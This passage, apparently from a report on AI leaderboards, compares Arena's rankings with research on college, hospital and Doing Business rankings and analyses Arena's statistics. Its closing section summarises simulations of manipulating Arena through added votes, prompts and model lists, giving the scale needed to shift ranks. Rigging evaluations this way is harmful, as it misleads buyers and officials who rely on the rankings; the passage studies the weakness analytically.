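That gives 77.8% for second of eight and 76.5% for fourth of sixteen. When two pens are otherwise identical, a difference of one percentage point is enough to decide between them. An experiment with water bottles gives stronger evidence of a mistake, because people still preferred the bottle from the shorter list although its relative position was worse.

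The preference weakened when participants read how many alternatives each option had beaten. When managers saw percentiles instead of positions, they no longer favoured the employee from the shorter list.

Another set of experiments seems to contradict these, because top-ranked items did better when they appeared in a longer list. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* summarises ten studies by Vivian Jieru Xie and colleagues. People who saw a list of the top 20 films rated the first three more highly than people who saw only those three, in the same order. A campus bakery sold more of its best-selling pastry when it displayed a top 20 than when it displayed a top five, but its total pastry sales did not change. In *Revisiting The Psychology Of Rankings*, Isaac (2024) adds that the film result held even when everyone knew that the full ranking had 250 films.

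The two findings fit together once it is clear what each experiment changed. Xie and colleagues kept the position fixed and changed only the length, so length was the only thing that could alter people's judgments. Barnea and colleagues changed both, and position outweighed length. A simple sum reproduces both patterns. Suppose an item loses one point for every item above it and gains 0.1 for every item below it:

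| Position | Items above | Items below | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Second of 20 | 1 | 18 | +0.8 |
| Second of 8 | 1 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Fourth of 16 | 3 | 12 | −1.8 |

In this sum, second of 20 scores higher than second of three, and second of eight scores higher than fourth of sixteen. Any weight between zero and a third for the items below gives the same two results, and reminding people how many rivals an option has beaten would raise that weight. The sum is only an illustration, and it doesn't account for Xie and colleagues' finding that people saw smaller differences between the top items on longer lists. A long table like Arena's, with 427 models, may therefore make the leaders look both better and more alike. The impression that they are alike would be accurate, since the top models there are very close.

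Percentiles make lists of different lengths comparable, but they can also mislead. Sevilla, Isaac and Bagchi (2018), in *Before You Share Your Company's Ranking, Read This*, report five experiments in which people paid too much attention to the number in a claim and too little to whether it was a place or a percentage. "Top 10 of 50" and "top 20%" describe the same achievement, but people tend to prefer whichever version has the smaller number, which is the percentage on lists of more than 100 items. In a cheese shop, a cheese that had placed in a field of 2,024 sold 35% more when its sign gave the rank as a percentage.

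The developer of the model in 42nd place on Arena's November table could truthfully advertise it as in the top 10%. The models below it include many old ones, such as the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Round numbers and changes of place

People also exaggerate the importance of some places on a list. In *The Top-Ten Effect*, Mathew Isaac and Robert Schindler report six studies in which people divided rankings into groups that end in round numbers, such as the top 10 or top 25. People gave an item more credit for rising from 11th to 10th than for rising from 10th to 9th. *Colleges pay attention* (2013), a press release about the research, quotes Isaac and Schindler's advice that an organisation just outside such a group should invest more in improving its rank, while one already in ninth place might not get its money's worth.

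This gives some support to the assumption in Chen and colleagues' model of leaderboard competition that the reward can jump at a particular rank, such as the cutoff for a top ten.

Isaac also describes research by Arpita Pandey and colleagues in which people thought better of an item that had climbed to its current rank than of one that had fallen to it. That can be sensible for a restaurant, where a fall may mean the cooking is getting worse. But Meta's Muse Wonder slipped a place on Arena in November because another model arrived. Its score hadn't changed, so readers who thought less of it for slipping would be reacting to the other model's arrival.

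### What a large majority implies

Arena's scores come from votes on which of two answers is better, a kind of result that people predictably misread. *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much Better* (Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau, 2025) shows that people who learn that a large majority prefers A tend to think the average person likes A far more than B, although the average gap is usually modest.

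The arithmetic starts with someone who rates two products from 1 to 10, with every pair of ratings equally likely. There are 100 possible pairs. Ten are ties, which a poll with only two options rules out, and A comes out ahead in 45 of the others. A leads by one point in nine of those pairs, by two points in eight, and so on down to a single pair with a gap of nine. The average lead among people who prefer A is therefore:

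(9×1 + 8×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 + 5×5 + 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 + 1×9) / 45 = 165/45 ≈ 3.67

The people who prefer B like it more by the same average amount. If 90% prefer A, the two groups partly cancel out:

0.9 × 3.67 − 0.1 × 3.67 ≈ 2.93

The expected gap is about 2.9 points out of a possible 9 at 90% agreement, but only 0.73 at 60%.

Real ratings behave much the same way. Overton and colleagues analyzed three public collections containing more than 600,000 ratings of jokes, 1.5 million of beers and 25 million of films. They compared thousands of pairs of jokes and more than 150,000 pairs of beers and films, counting only people who had rated both items. The average gaps were very close to those the arithmetic predicts. In one pair of jokes, a 62% majority rated one joke higher, and the average gap was 1.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Another pair had an 84% majority and a large gap of 6.2 points,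 so a big majority does indicate something about how much better an item is.

In one experiment, 200 people saw that 74% of 100 raters preferred one beer to another, and built a chart of how far apart they thought the raters' scores for the two beers would be. About nine in ten overestimated the average gap, as did about the same proportion for a pair with a 94% majority. In another experiment, 402 people estimated the most likely difference between ratings of two jokes when 61% of raters found the first one funnier. The true answer was 2 points, but the average guess was 4.2. Guesses changed little when people read and rated the jokes first.

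Training did not prevent this error either, though the size of the effect in one test depends on which answer counts as correct. Overton and colleagues asked 86 master's students on a data analytics course about two wines rated from 1 to 6. When 90% of tasters preferred wine A, 93% of the students chose a rating gap larger than the "correct" answer of 0 to 1 point. But the same arithmetic on a six-point scale gives an average gap of about 1.9, so 1 to 2 points seems a fair answer too. If that answer is accepted, 64% guessed too high. With a 60% majority, the arithmetic gives about 0.5, and three-quarters of the students still chose a gap above 1.

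The mistake also affects what people buy. Overton and colleagues offered 451 people a choice between a hotel at $125 a night and one at $98. When participants read that 70% of guests rated the expensive hotel higher, 76% chose it. When they instead read average ratings of 87 and 75 out of 100, 42% did. The researchers picked the 12-point gap because it corresponded to a 70% majority in their simulations. But the ratings also showed that the cheaper hotel was good, which the 70% figure could not, so some people may have chosen it because of its own rating rather than the size of the gap.

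Explanation reduced the error but didn't remove it. In a further experiment, some participants were shown the true spread of differences between two beers that raters were evenly split on before they did the beer task. Small differences were the most common. The share who overestimated the average gap fell from 95% to 61%.

Majorities are a better guide than averages to who will win. Overton and colleagues gave 600 people results from a pre-election poll and asked them to predict the vote share of the leading party, which went on to win 54%. Those who saw the percentage of respondents intending to vote for each party guessed 43% on average, and those who saw average ratings of how likely people were to vote for the party guessed 38%.

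### The same arithmetic on Arena

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how Arena picks pairs of models to reduce the uncertainty in their scores, so the votes do not come from a simple poll on every pair. But each gap in score still corresponds to a predicted majority, and Overton and colleagues' arithmetic turns that majority into an expected gap in liking:

| Gap on Arena, 22 November 2026 | Predicted majority | Expected gap if users rated answers from 1 to 10 |
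|---|---|---|
| First and second place (7 points) | 51.0% | 0.07 |
| First and tenth place (26 points) | 53.7% | 0.27 |
| A gap of 100 points | 64.0% | 1.03 |
| First place and Granite 4.1 8B (222 points) | 78.2% | 2.07 |

Arena's users don't give ratings, so the last column is only an illustration. It assumes every rating is equally likely. If most answers would earn a 7 or an 8, the gaps would be smaller still. They could also be much larger. Overton and colleagues note that their result doesn't hold when people love one option and hate the other, which can happen with requests for code when one program runs and the other fails. So a 64% majority on coding prompts may reflect a much bigger difference in quality than a 64% majority on cover letters.

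Overton and colleagues expect that people would infer almost no difference from an even split. A reader who learned that 51% of users prefer the top model to the second would probably conclude, correctly, that the two are about equal. Ranks alone don't show this, so for the leading models the win rate would correct a false impression that the rank creates. The win rate is more likely to exaggerate differences further down the ranking, where a reader might take the 78% majority over Granite 4.1 8B to mean that the small model is poor.

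### Experiments with AI models

There appears to be no published experiment in which people, including officials, choose or judge AI models from a leaderboard. The closest work is *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of an interactive leaderboard whose users can decide how much each type of prompt counts. One participant choosing a model for teaching mathematics kept the school and early university questions and left out advanced topics. Another noticed that less prominent models sometimes beat flagship ones on particular tasks. The study describes how people used the tool but cannot show how much it changed their choices. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) draws on interviews with eight computer scientists, five of whom wanted results broken down by task. What people say they want in interviews may differ from what draws their attention.

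Most of the experiments used consumer goods or imaginary job candidates, and participants had little reason to investigate further. A ministry that buys an AI system can try it for a month and ask for test results, which may weaken the influence of a rank. Experience alone seems to offer less protection, since managers and data analytics students made the same errors as everyone else. The experiments also provide little evidence about safety decisions, because participants chose between options or judged how good they were, and never had to decide whether an option was too dangerous to approve.

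*A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (2016) randomly assigned health-care decision-makers to compare hospitals using either a ranked table or a funnel plot, a chart that shows which results differ by more than chance would explain. It then looked at the actions each group suggested. A similar test for AI would be practical. It could give some officials a model's rank and others its results against a safety threshold, and ask both groups whether the model needs extra safeguards.

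## Field studies of college, hospital and country rankings

In laboratory experiments, a rank can change people's choices even when it gives them no new information. Researchers have looked for the same effect in decisions about surgery, university and national law. But a hospital that improves will probably rise in the rankings and attract more patients even if no patient reads them. A convincing study therefore needs cases where the rank changed without a change in quality.

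### Patients and hospital rankings

*U.S. News and World Report*, the magazine behind the college rankings that Qian studied, also publishes yearly lists of the best American hospitals in up to 17 specialties. *Reacting to Rankings* (Pope, 2008) tested whether patients follow these lists, using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Medicare patients can choose their hospital, and because Medicare's prices are fixed, a hospital that rose in the rankings could not charge more for treating them.

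Pope compared each hospital department with itself from year to year. In simplified form, his equation is:

log(patients) = b × (last autumn's rank) + d + y + error

Here d is a constant for each department, which accounts for lasting features such as its size and city, and y is a constant for each year. Pope reversed the ranks, so a positive b means that departments gain patients when they rise. He found that climbing one place brought a department 0.88% more non-emergency patients. Departments moved about 5.5 places a year on average, so the rankings changed their number of non-emergency Medicare patients by about 5% a year. Overtaking another hospital in the same state, which usually requires climbing several places nationally, brought 6.8% more non-emergency patients.

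A hospital that opened a new cancer wing might rise in the rankings and attract more patients even if the rankings had no influence, so Pope looked for signs of this. The number of emergency patients, who have little time to choose a hospital, did not change with rank. *U.S. News* also used figures one to three years old, so patients who noticed improvements themselves should have started arriving before the new list came out. But the effect of a rank not yet published was less than half that of a published one, and not statistically significant.

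The magazine also prints a quality score beside each rank, which let Pope hold the score constant. In 1997, for example, the University of California's San Francisco hospital ranked sixth for digestive disorders and its Los Angeles hospital seventh. A year later San Francisco's score had fallen enough to put it eighth. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount, but neither changed place. If patients responded to scores rather than ranks, the two changes should have affected their choices equally. Across the whole sample, the estimated effect of rank stayed about the same size after Pope controlled for the score, but became less precise.

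People reacted to the rank even though a more detailed number was printed next to it, but they were not necessarily ignoring good medical evidence. *U.S. News* gave equal weight to a survey of hospitals' reputations among doctors, death rates and a group of other measures. But reputation varied far more between hospitals than death rates did, and it alone explained about 95% of the variation in the scores for 2000, compared with less than 1% for death rates.

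Pope estimates that the U.S. News & World Report hospital rankings changed the hospital choices of more than 15,000 Medicare patients between 1993 and 2004, which moved about $750 million between hospitals. He did not measure whether those patients recovered better, and his data can't show whether the patients or the doctors who referred them were reading the magazine.

Since 1991 New York State has published each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, which is closer to an absolute measure than a ranking is. Pope describes two studies of the effect on patient numbers. One found that hospitals flagged as significantly worse than the state average lost patients, while those flagged as better gained none. The other found no change in hospitals' shares of heart patients. Dranove and colleagues, whom Pope cites, found that publishing the rates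 made hospitals and surgeons more selective about whom they treated, and that New York did worse than comparable states as a result, so an absolute measure can also distort behaviour if the people it measures can choose their cases.

### Applicants and college rankings

Before its 1996 edition, *U.S. News* ranked only the top 25 American universities and listed the next 25 alphabetically, though it printed the underlying data for all 50. From 1996 it ranked all 50. Qian explains that the economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith used this change as a natural experiment, comparing how applications responded to a college's standing in the ranked and the alphabetical parts of the list.

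*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) reports that moving up one place in the U.S. News rankings raises a college's applications by about 1%. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had the data and method to work it out. Few applicants seem to have done so, as one would expect if attention is limited.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. An earlier version of the paper, which Qian summarises, estimated it at about 2% per place and found no significant effect on the share of admitted students who enrolled, or on their test scores. Applying to one more college takes little effort, while enrolling commits a student for years, so rank may influence where students apply more than which college they choose.

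For years, the printed magazine's first page of rankings ended at about 50th place, and colleges from 51st down appeared on the next page. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) compared colleges on either side of this break from 2004 to 2013. Its method, regression discontinuity, assumes that a college in 51st place is almost as good as one in 50th. If applications decline smoothly down the list but drop suddenly at the page break, something other than quality probably caused the drop.

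Applications were about 2% lower outside the top 50 when the researchers used the whole list, and up to 6% lower when they concentrated on colleges near the boundary. They ran the same test at places where the page did not end:

| Boundary tested | Estimated change in applications just beyond it |
|---|---|
| 25th place | +0.4% |
| 35th place | +0.1% |
| 50th place, where the first page ended | −4.6% to −6.0% |
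| 65th place | −1.8% |
| 75th place | +1.5% |

Only the drop at 50th is larger than chance would easily explain. Neither the magazine's overall score nor tuition fees jumped there. Meyer and colleagues found no effect at 10th place, where laboratory work on round numbers would predict one, but very few colleges crossed that line. Only two national universities entered the top 10 between 2005 and 2013, and three left it.

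The page break seems to have mattered less as readers moved online. The drop was 7% to 8% in 2004–2008 and 4% to 5% in 2009–2013, when it was no longer statistically significant. The later estimate has a wide margin of error, so the effect may have shrunk without disappearing. The effect was clearer among small liberal arts colleges than among national universities. Meyer and colleagues estimate that each national university between 51st and 60th place lost about 140 students a year this way. Some of those students may have ended up at worse colleges because they competed for places just above the line when equally good colleges below it were easier to get into.

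Other research casts doubt on how much each single place matters. According to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Study: University Rankings Influence Number and Competitiveness of Applicants*, Reback and Alter found that being in the *U.S. News* top 25 came with 6% to 10% more applications, but that a college's exact position did not predict how many it received. That fits the page-break result better than it fits Luca and Smith's 1% per place. Applicants may use a ranking mainly to decide which colleges to consider.

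### What law schools did about their rank

Colleges have good reason to respond to rankings if applicants care about them. For *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder (2009) interviewed law school staff. One dean said that almost every decision now began with asking how it would affect the school's ranking.

Some law schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for academics at other schools, because those academics fill in the reputation survey used in the ranking. Most administrators admitted that they hardly read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Many schools also moved scholarship money from students in financial need to applicants with high scores on the law school admission test, since the average score of new students counts towards rank.

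Rankings also changed the work of careers staff, who spent more time finding out whether every graduate had a job and less time advising students or contacting employers. Some felt torn when a student could either take a poor job in time for the school's statistics or wait for a better one.

Other tactics had no educational purpose. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher in return for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave. Some schools encouraged professors to take leave in the spring, because the magazine counted staff in the autumn. Others moved admitted students with weak test scores into part-time or evening programmes that the selectivity figures excluded.

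Interviews like these show how people respond to a ranking, but not how often or how much. Most educators resent the rankings, so staff may blame them for changes that would have happened anyway. Espeland and Sauder also had no unranked law schools for comparison. The sandwich vouchers and the timing of leave are harder to attribute to other causes, because schools would have little reason for them except to change a number.

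Schools also choose which rankings to display. Luca and Smith, in *Strategic Disclosure*, examined the websites of 240 MBA programmes and found that middle-ranked schools were the most likely to display their rankings and top schools the least likely. Meyer and colleagues note that some business schools replace an exact position with a phrase such as "top 20". Espeland and Sauder see an advantage in having several business school rankings, because no single one has as much power over business schools as *U.S. News* has over law schools.

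### Governments and the Ease of Doing Business index

The closest parallel to AI policy is the World Bank's ranking of countries by how easy their laws made it to start and run a company. The ranking, which ran for years, rewarded rules that were quicker and cheaper to follow, and was meant to put pressure on governments. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 paper by Bank staff: "As in sports, once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

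Governments began to compete for higher ranks in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said in 2006 that he wanted the country in the top 10 by 2010. Vladimir Putin set Russia the goal of rising from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Doshi and colleagues collected news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank.

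More than 50 countries had reform committees that used the index. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. They also gained more places per reform, about 1.03 compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees picked reforms for their effect on rank. But governments that already want reform are more likely to set up a committee, and the researchers did not know when each committee began work.

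They also looked for a change in 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking. It had been publishing the data since 2002, so a sudden improvement after 2006 would suggest that the ranking itself had an effect. They examined four measures of how hard it is to start a company and allowed for the general trend towards simpler rules. Two measures improved by more than the trend, with costs about 5% lower and the number of procedures about 2% lower. Both results are statistically significant only by a loose standard. The Bank had published a list of the best and worst performers a year earlier, which would make any sudden change harder to detect.

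Officials often said that a better rank would attract investors. To test that belief, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about India without naming the country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who saw 30th were about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. They were hardly more willing than those who saw no rank, so most of the difference came from the harm done by the bad rank. The investors weren't necessarily making a mistake, because the rank was all they had been told about the country's regulations.

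When Narendra Modi became prime minister of India in 2014, the country ranked about 130th in the Bank's index, and he aimed first for 50th and then for 30th. His officials drew up 46 proposals that closely matched the items in the index, and cut the official time for registering a business from 27 days to one. The government also ranked India's own states on a 98-point plan and lobbied the Bank for better scores. India later climbed 30 places in a single year. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that Modi should ask Indians whether doing business had really become easier.

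Some evidence supported Gandhi. The index mostly measured what the law required. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, whose work Doshi and colleagues describe, compared the index with surveys of firms and found large differences. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones. Unions objected that the index treated worker protections as a cost, and the Bank eventually removed the labour items.

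### How the index ended

Doshi and colleagues looked for signs that countries were gaming the index and found no systematic evidence. A scandal inside the Bank ended the index. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions, and the Bank paused the next edition, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

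*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports investigators' findings that World Bank staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, then changed three of China's indicators. China would otherwise have ranked 85th. The investigators alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior official at the Bank, had become directly involved. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. CFO, a business magazine, quotes a *New York Times* report that the findings underscored the pressure on the Bank to accommodate China, its third-largest shareholder.

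The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report on 16 September, the day after the investigators submitted their findings. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, notes that the World Economic Forum, the Heritage Foundation and the Fraser Institute had all used the report's data in their own indexes. Because these indexes shared data, comparing them might not have exposed an error in it.

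### The case for these rankings

The World Bank (2020) defended its Doing Business report as a way to build momentum for reform, even as it announced corrections to the report's data. Business rules did get simpler in many countries. In 2002 only 13% of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a company, and by 2014 half did. The share of countries where starting a company took about a week rose from under 5% to nearly a quarter. Some of these changes began before the ranking, but a shopkeeper who waits a week instead of two months benefits whatever the government's motive was. A low rank also gave reformers an argument against officials and protected companies that profited from the old rules.

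Rankings also helped applicants and patients. Few families know much about distant colleges, and Espeland and Sauder accept that rankings give them comparisons they could not easily get elsewhere. Before Pope's study, economists had doubted that patients could respond to hospital quality at all, given distance, insurance rules and doctors' referrals. If patients do respond, hospitals have a reason to improve. NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* argues that rankings could also encourage public colleges to raise their quality, because they reach voters, who influence how much money the colleges get.

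These arguments are strongest where the ranking measures something people want and the ranked organisation can improve its position only by providing it. A ranking based on how simple it is to register a company meets that condition fairly well, but one based on a reputation survey that schools can influence with brochures does not.

### What carries over to AI

The way organisations respond to being ranked is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Like law schools, AI developers know which tests count and can spend money on them, though some of that spending will help users more than brochures help students. Governments might also treat a country's place in an AI index as a goal, as they did with the Bank's index. A minister could then claim success for a national model in the top ten without showing that it was reliable enough for a tax office or a clinic.

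The problem at the Bank also applies to any leaderboard whose operator needs the goodwill of the companies it ranks. Readers can't see this kind of pressure in a table, so they can only look for published data and outside checks.

Cut-offs probably matter for AI models too. Arena's table has hundreds of rows, and a news site that prints only the first ten creates a cut-off like the page break in the college rankings. The models just below it may be almost as good as those just above it, as the colleges in 51st place were.

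Unlike college applicants, buyers of AI can give the same task to three models in an afternoon and change supplier the next month if they chose badly. That should weaken the effect of rank on everyday purchases, and where the top models are nearly tied, a buyer who just picks the first one loses little. Larger commitments are more like choosing a college. A ministry that signs a three-year contract may favor whichever model led in the week it decided, and when rankings change weekly, that lead may be partly luck.

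A short trial of an AI model reveals little about its safety, and a patient can't try out a heart operation beforehand, so AI users and patients both depend on what others publish. In New York, patients seemed to notice the warnings about poor hospitals but not the praise for good ones.

Researchers could apply Pope's method to AI by tracking how much customers use a model when its rank changes but its score barely moves. A good case would be two established models that swap places because a few more votes came in. Muse Wonder's slip on Arena would be a poor case, because the new Google model that overtook it could have taken customers from Meta even if nobody had looked at the ranking.

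## Statistical studies of Arena votes

Arena estimates its scores from a sample of votes, so another sample would give slightly different scores and sometimes a different order. Because Arena publishes some of its votes, outside statisticians can estimate how much of the order comes from chance. They study only relative quality, such as whether the third-place model is really better than the sixth-place one.

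### Margins of error

The September table that IT之家 reproduced gives a margin beside each score. Claude Fable 5, which led by two points, had a margin of plus or minus 5 points from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, in second place, had a margin of plus or minus 4 points from 72,099 votes. Each margin describes a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the model's true score about 95 times in 100. The true score is the one the model would reach with unlimited votes from the same sort of users on the same sort of prompts.

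Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many votes. A month earlier, IT之家 reported a margin of error of 6 points for Claude Fable 5, which then had 17,799 votes.

The gap between two models has its own margin of error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that margin is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points, so the true difference could be anything from an 8-point lead for Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.6 to a 4-point deficit. Given no other information, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was really better is about 73%.

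Many readers use an overly cautious test, checking only whether two models' intervals overlap. If two models are 8 points apart and each has a margin of 5 points, their intervals overlap. But the margin on the gap between them is 7.1 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

### Rank intervals

The rank interval beside each position on Arena expresses this uncertainty as a range of places. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build such an interval by comparing a model with every other model. If three models are significantly better, its best possible place is fourth. The number of significantly worse models determines its lowest possible place in the same way.

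With 45 models, each is compared with the 44 others in each direction, and a few of those comparisons would look significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore require the clearest difference to pass a test 44 times as strict as usual, the next clearest a test 43 times as strict, and so on until a difference fails its test.

They applied this to a public set of 140,000 Arena votes on models released up to mid-2025, and compared the results with the "rank spread" that Arena itself publishes:

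| Place by score | Model | Score | Arena's rank spread | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,126 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | o3 | 1,083 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,064 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | 1,030 | 10–19 | 9–20 |
| 20 | Gemma 3 27B | 1,015 | 14–24 | 11–24 |
| 32 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 977 | 27–32 | 25–35 |
| 41 | Llama 3.3 70B | 914 | 41–44 | 41–45 |

The two versions agree for 23 of the 45 models, including the whole top ten. Nearly all the other recomputed intervals are wider than Arena's, usually by a few places. Arena's own intervals are therefore reasonably accurate at the top and slightly too narrow in the middle, where GPT-4.1 could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 20th.

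Neuhof and Benjamini's stricter method matters most when models are equally good. In simulations with such ties, its intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals made by redrawing the data at random and ranking the models again.

In this dataset, 89 points separated first place from tenth. By November 2026 the gap had narrowed to 26 points, but the margins of error had shrunk much less, so rank intervals near the top probably overlap more now.

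### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores exactly. Every change of leader they report is therefore real, although their method may miss an even smaller set.

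Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era was enough to change which model ranked first. In both votes, the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a strong model should win nearly all such comparisons, so losing one lowers its score more than losing to a close rival.

Arena has also published rankings in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings of this kind, and it took 29 removals to change which models shared first place. They ran the same check on other data:

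| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | not reported |

The basketball result suggests that this fragility is not specific to AI. Any ranking whose top two are nearly tied will depend on a few results. MT-bench's ranking was much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But MT-bench compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models are probably larger.

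Removing the two most influential votes is a far harsher test than removing votes at random. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the leader never changed.

Changing the top-ranked model today would probably require removing more than two votes. If Claude Fable 5's opponents were about as strong as it was, removing roughly 150 of its wins, or about 0.6% of its votes, would have erased its two-point lead in September.

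Published margins of error may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if votes were independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's public data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many votes. Ten votes from one person reveal less about users in general than one vote each from ten people.

Voters also differ in how carefully they judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers this problem in rankings made by AI judges. Treating every judge as equally reliable biased the scores, and adding data narrowed the margins of error around the wrong scores. The study did not cover Arena's human voters, but a margin of error cannot correct for that kind of bias in their votes either.

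### The winner's curse

The model at the top of a ranked list is usually both good and lucky. Sorting by score favours models whose chance errors are positive, so the leader's score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a margin of 5 points. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is 5/1.96, or about 2.55 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre:

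1.54 × 2.55 ≈ 3.9

If ten models were identical, the leader's score would be about 4 points too high by chance, twice the gap between first and second place in September 2026. The runner-up's score would also be too high, so the leader would be ahead by about 1.4 points on average. A 2-point lead is therefore not much larger than chance alone would usually produce.

The same calculation gives some support to the list as a whole. The scores of ten equally good models would span about 8 points on average from first to tenth, and more than 11 points only one time in twenty. September's top ten spanned 15 points, so they were probably not all equally good.

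In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (November 2026) correct for the winner's curse on benchmarks where every model attempts the same tasks. They draw a random sample of tasks, smaller than the full benchmark, and measure how far the top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of draws, scale it down because the full benchmark is less noisy than a small sample, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

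The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks and exceeded one point on seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two entries tied for first with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Thirteen of the 173 entries are in a leading group that the tasks cannot separate. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

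To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

They did not test Arena, where each vote compares only two models' answers to one prompt. The winner's curse still applies there, and a developer adds another round of selection if it tries several private variants and lists only the best.

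### Why other models affect a model's rank

On Arena, adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of two others. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Earlier research they cite found that Bradley-Terry scores in effect combine users' preferences the same way.

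Suppose six users prefer model A to B and B to C, while four prefer B to C and C to A:

| Model | Points when only A and B are listed | Points when C is listed too |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 14 |
| C | – | 4 |

A beats B by six votes to four whether or not C is on the list. But adding C puts B first, because all ten users prefer B to C and only six prefer A to C. If each model had a single strength, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, adding C would change the order of A and B only by chance. Here it changes the order because users have different tastes.

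Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models to measure how including or excluding one family of models, such as all the Claude models, changes the ranks of the others. Some models moved by up to four places. The Claude family had the strongest effect, partly because one Claude model had taken part in 14,000 votes, more than any other model. Removing the same number of votes at random produced some of this movement but not all. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models Arena lists.

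The assumption that a single score can describe a model's strength also fails for closely related models. Users who compare two versions of one model have only a few differences to judge. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that these comparisons were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. For different models from the same company, the figure was 1.12. A customer deciding whether to upgrade should therefore expect a slightly clearer difference than the scores suggest. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters little to readers who look only at the ranks.

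### Manipulation and defences

Fleisig and colleagues also simulated deliberate manipulation of votes, prompts and the list of models. Each kind raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of two raised one model by 45 places. Models that scored just below a cluster of others were the easiest to move. The simulations used stored data and do not show that any company has done this. They also partly assume that a manipulator can tell which anonymous model wrote which answer.

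These tests added votes and prompts amounting to at most a tenth of the dataset. The effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and a tenth of the votes in November's main text table would be more than 900,000. Arena's tables for code and web search have many fewer votes, so they are easier to shift. Small changes near the top may also take far fewer added votes. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings.

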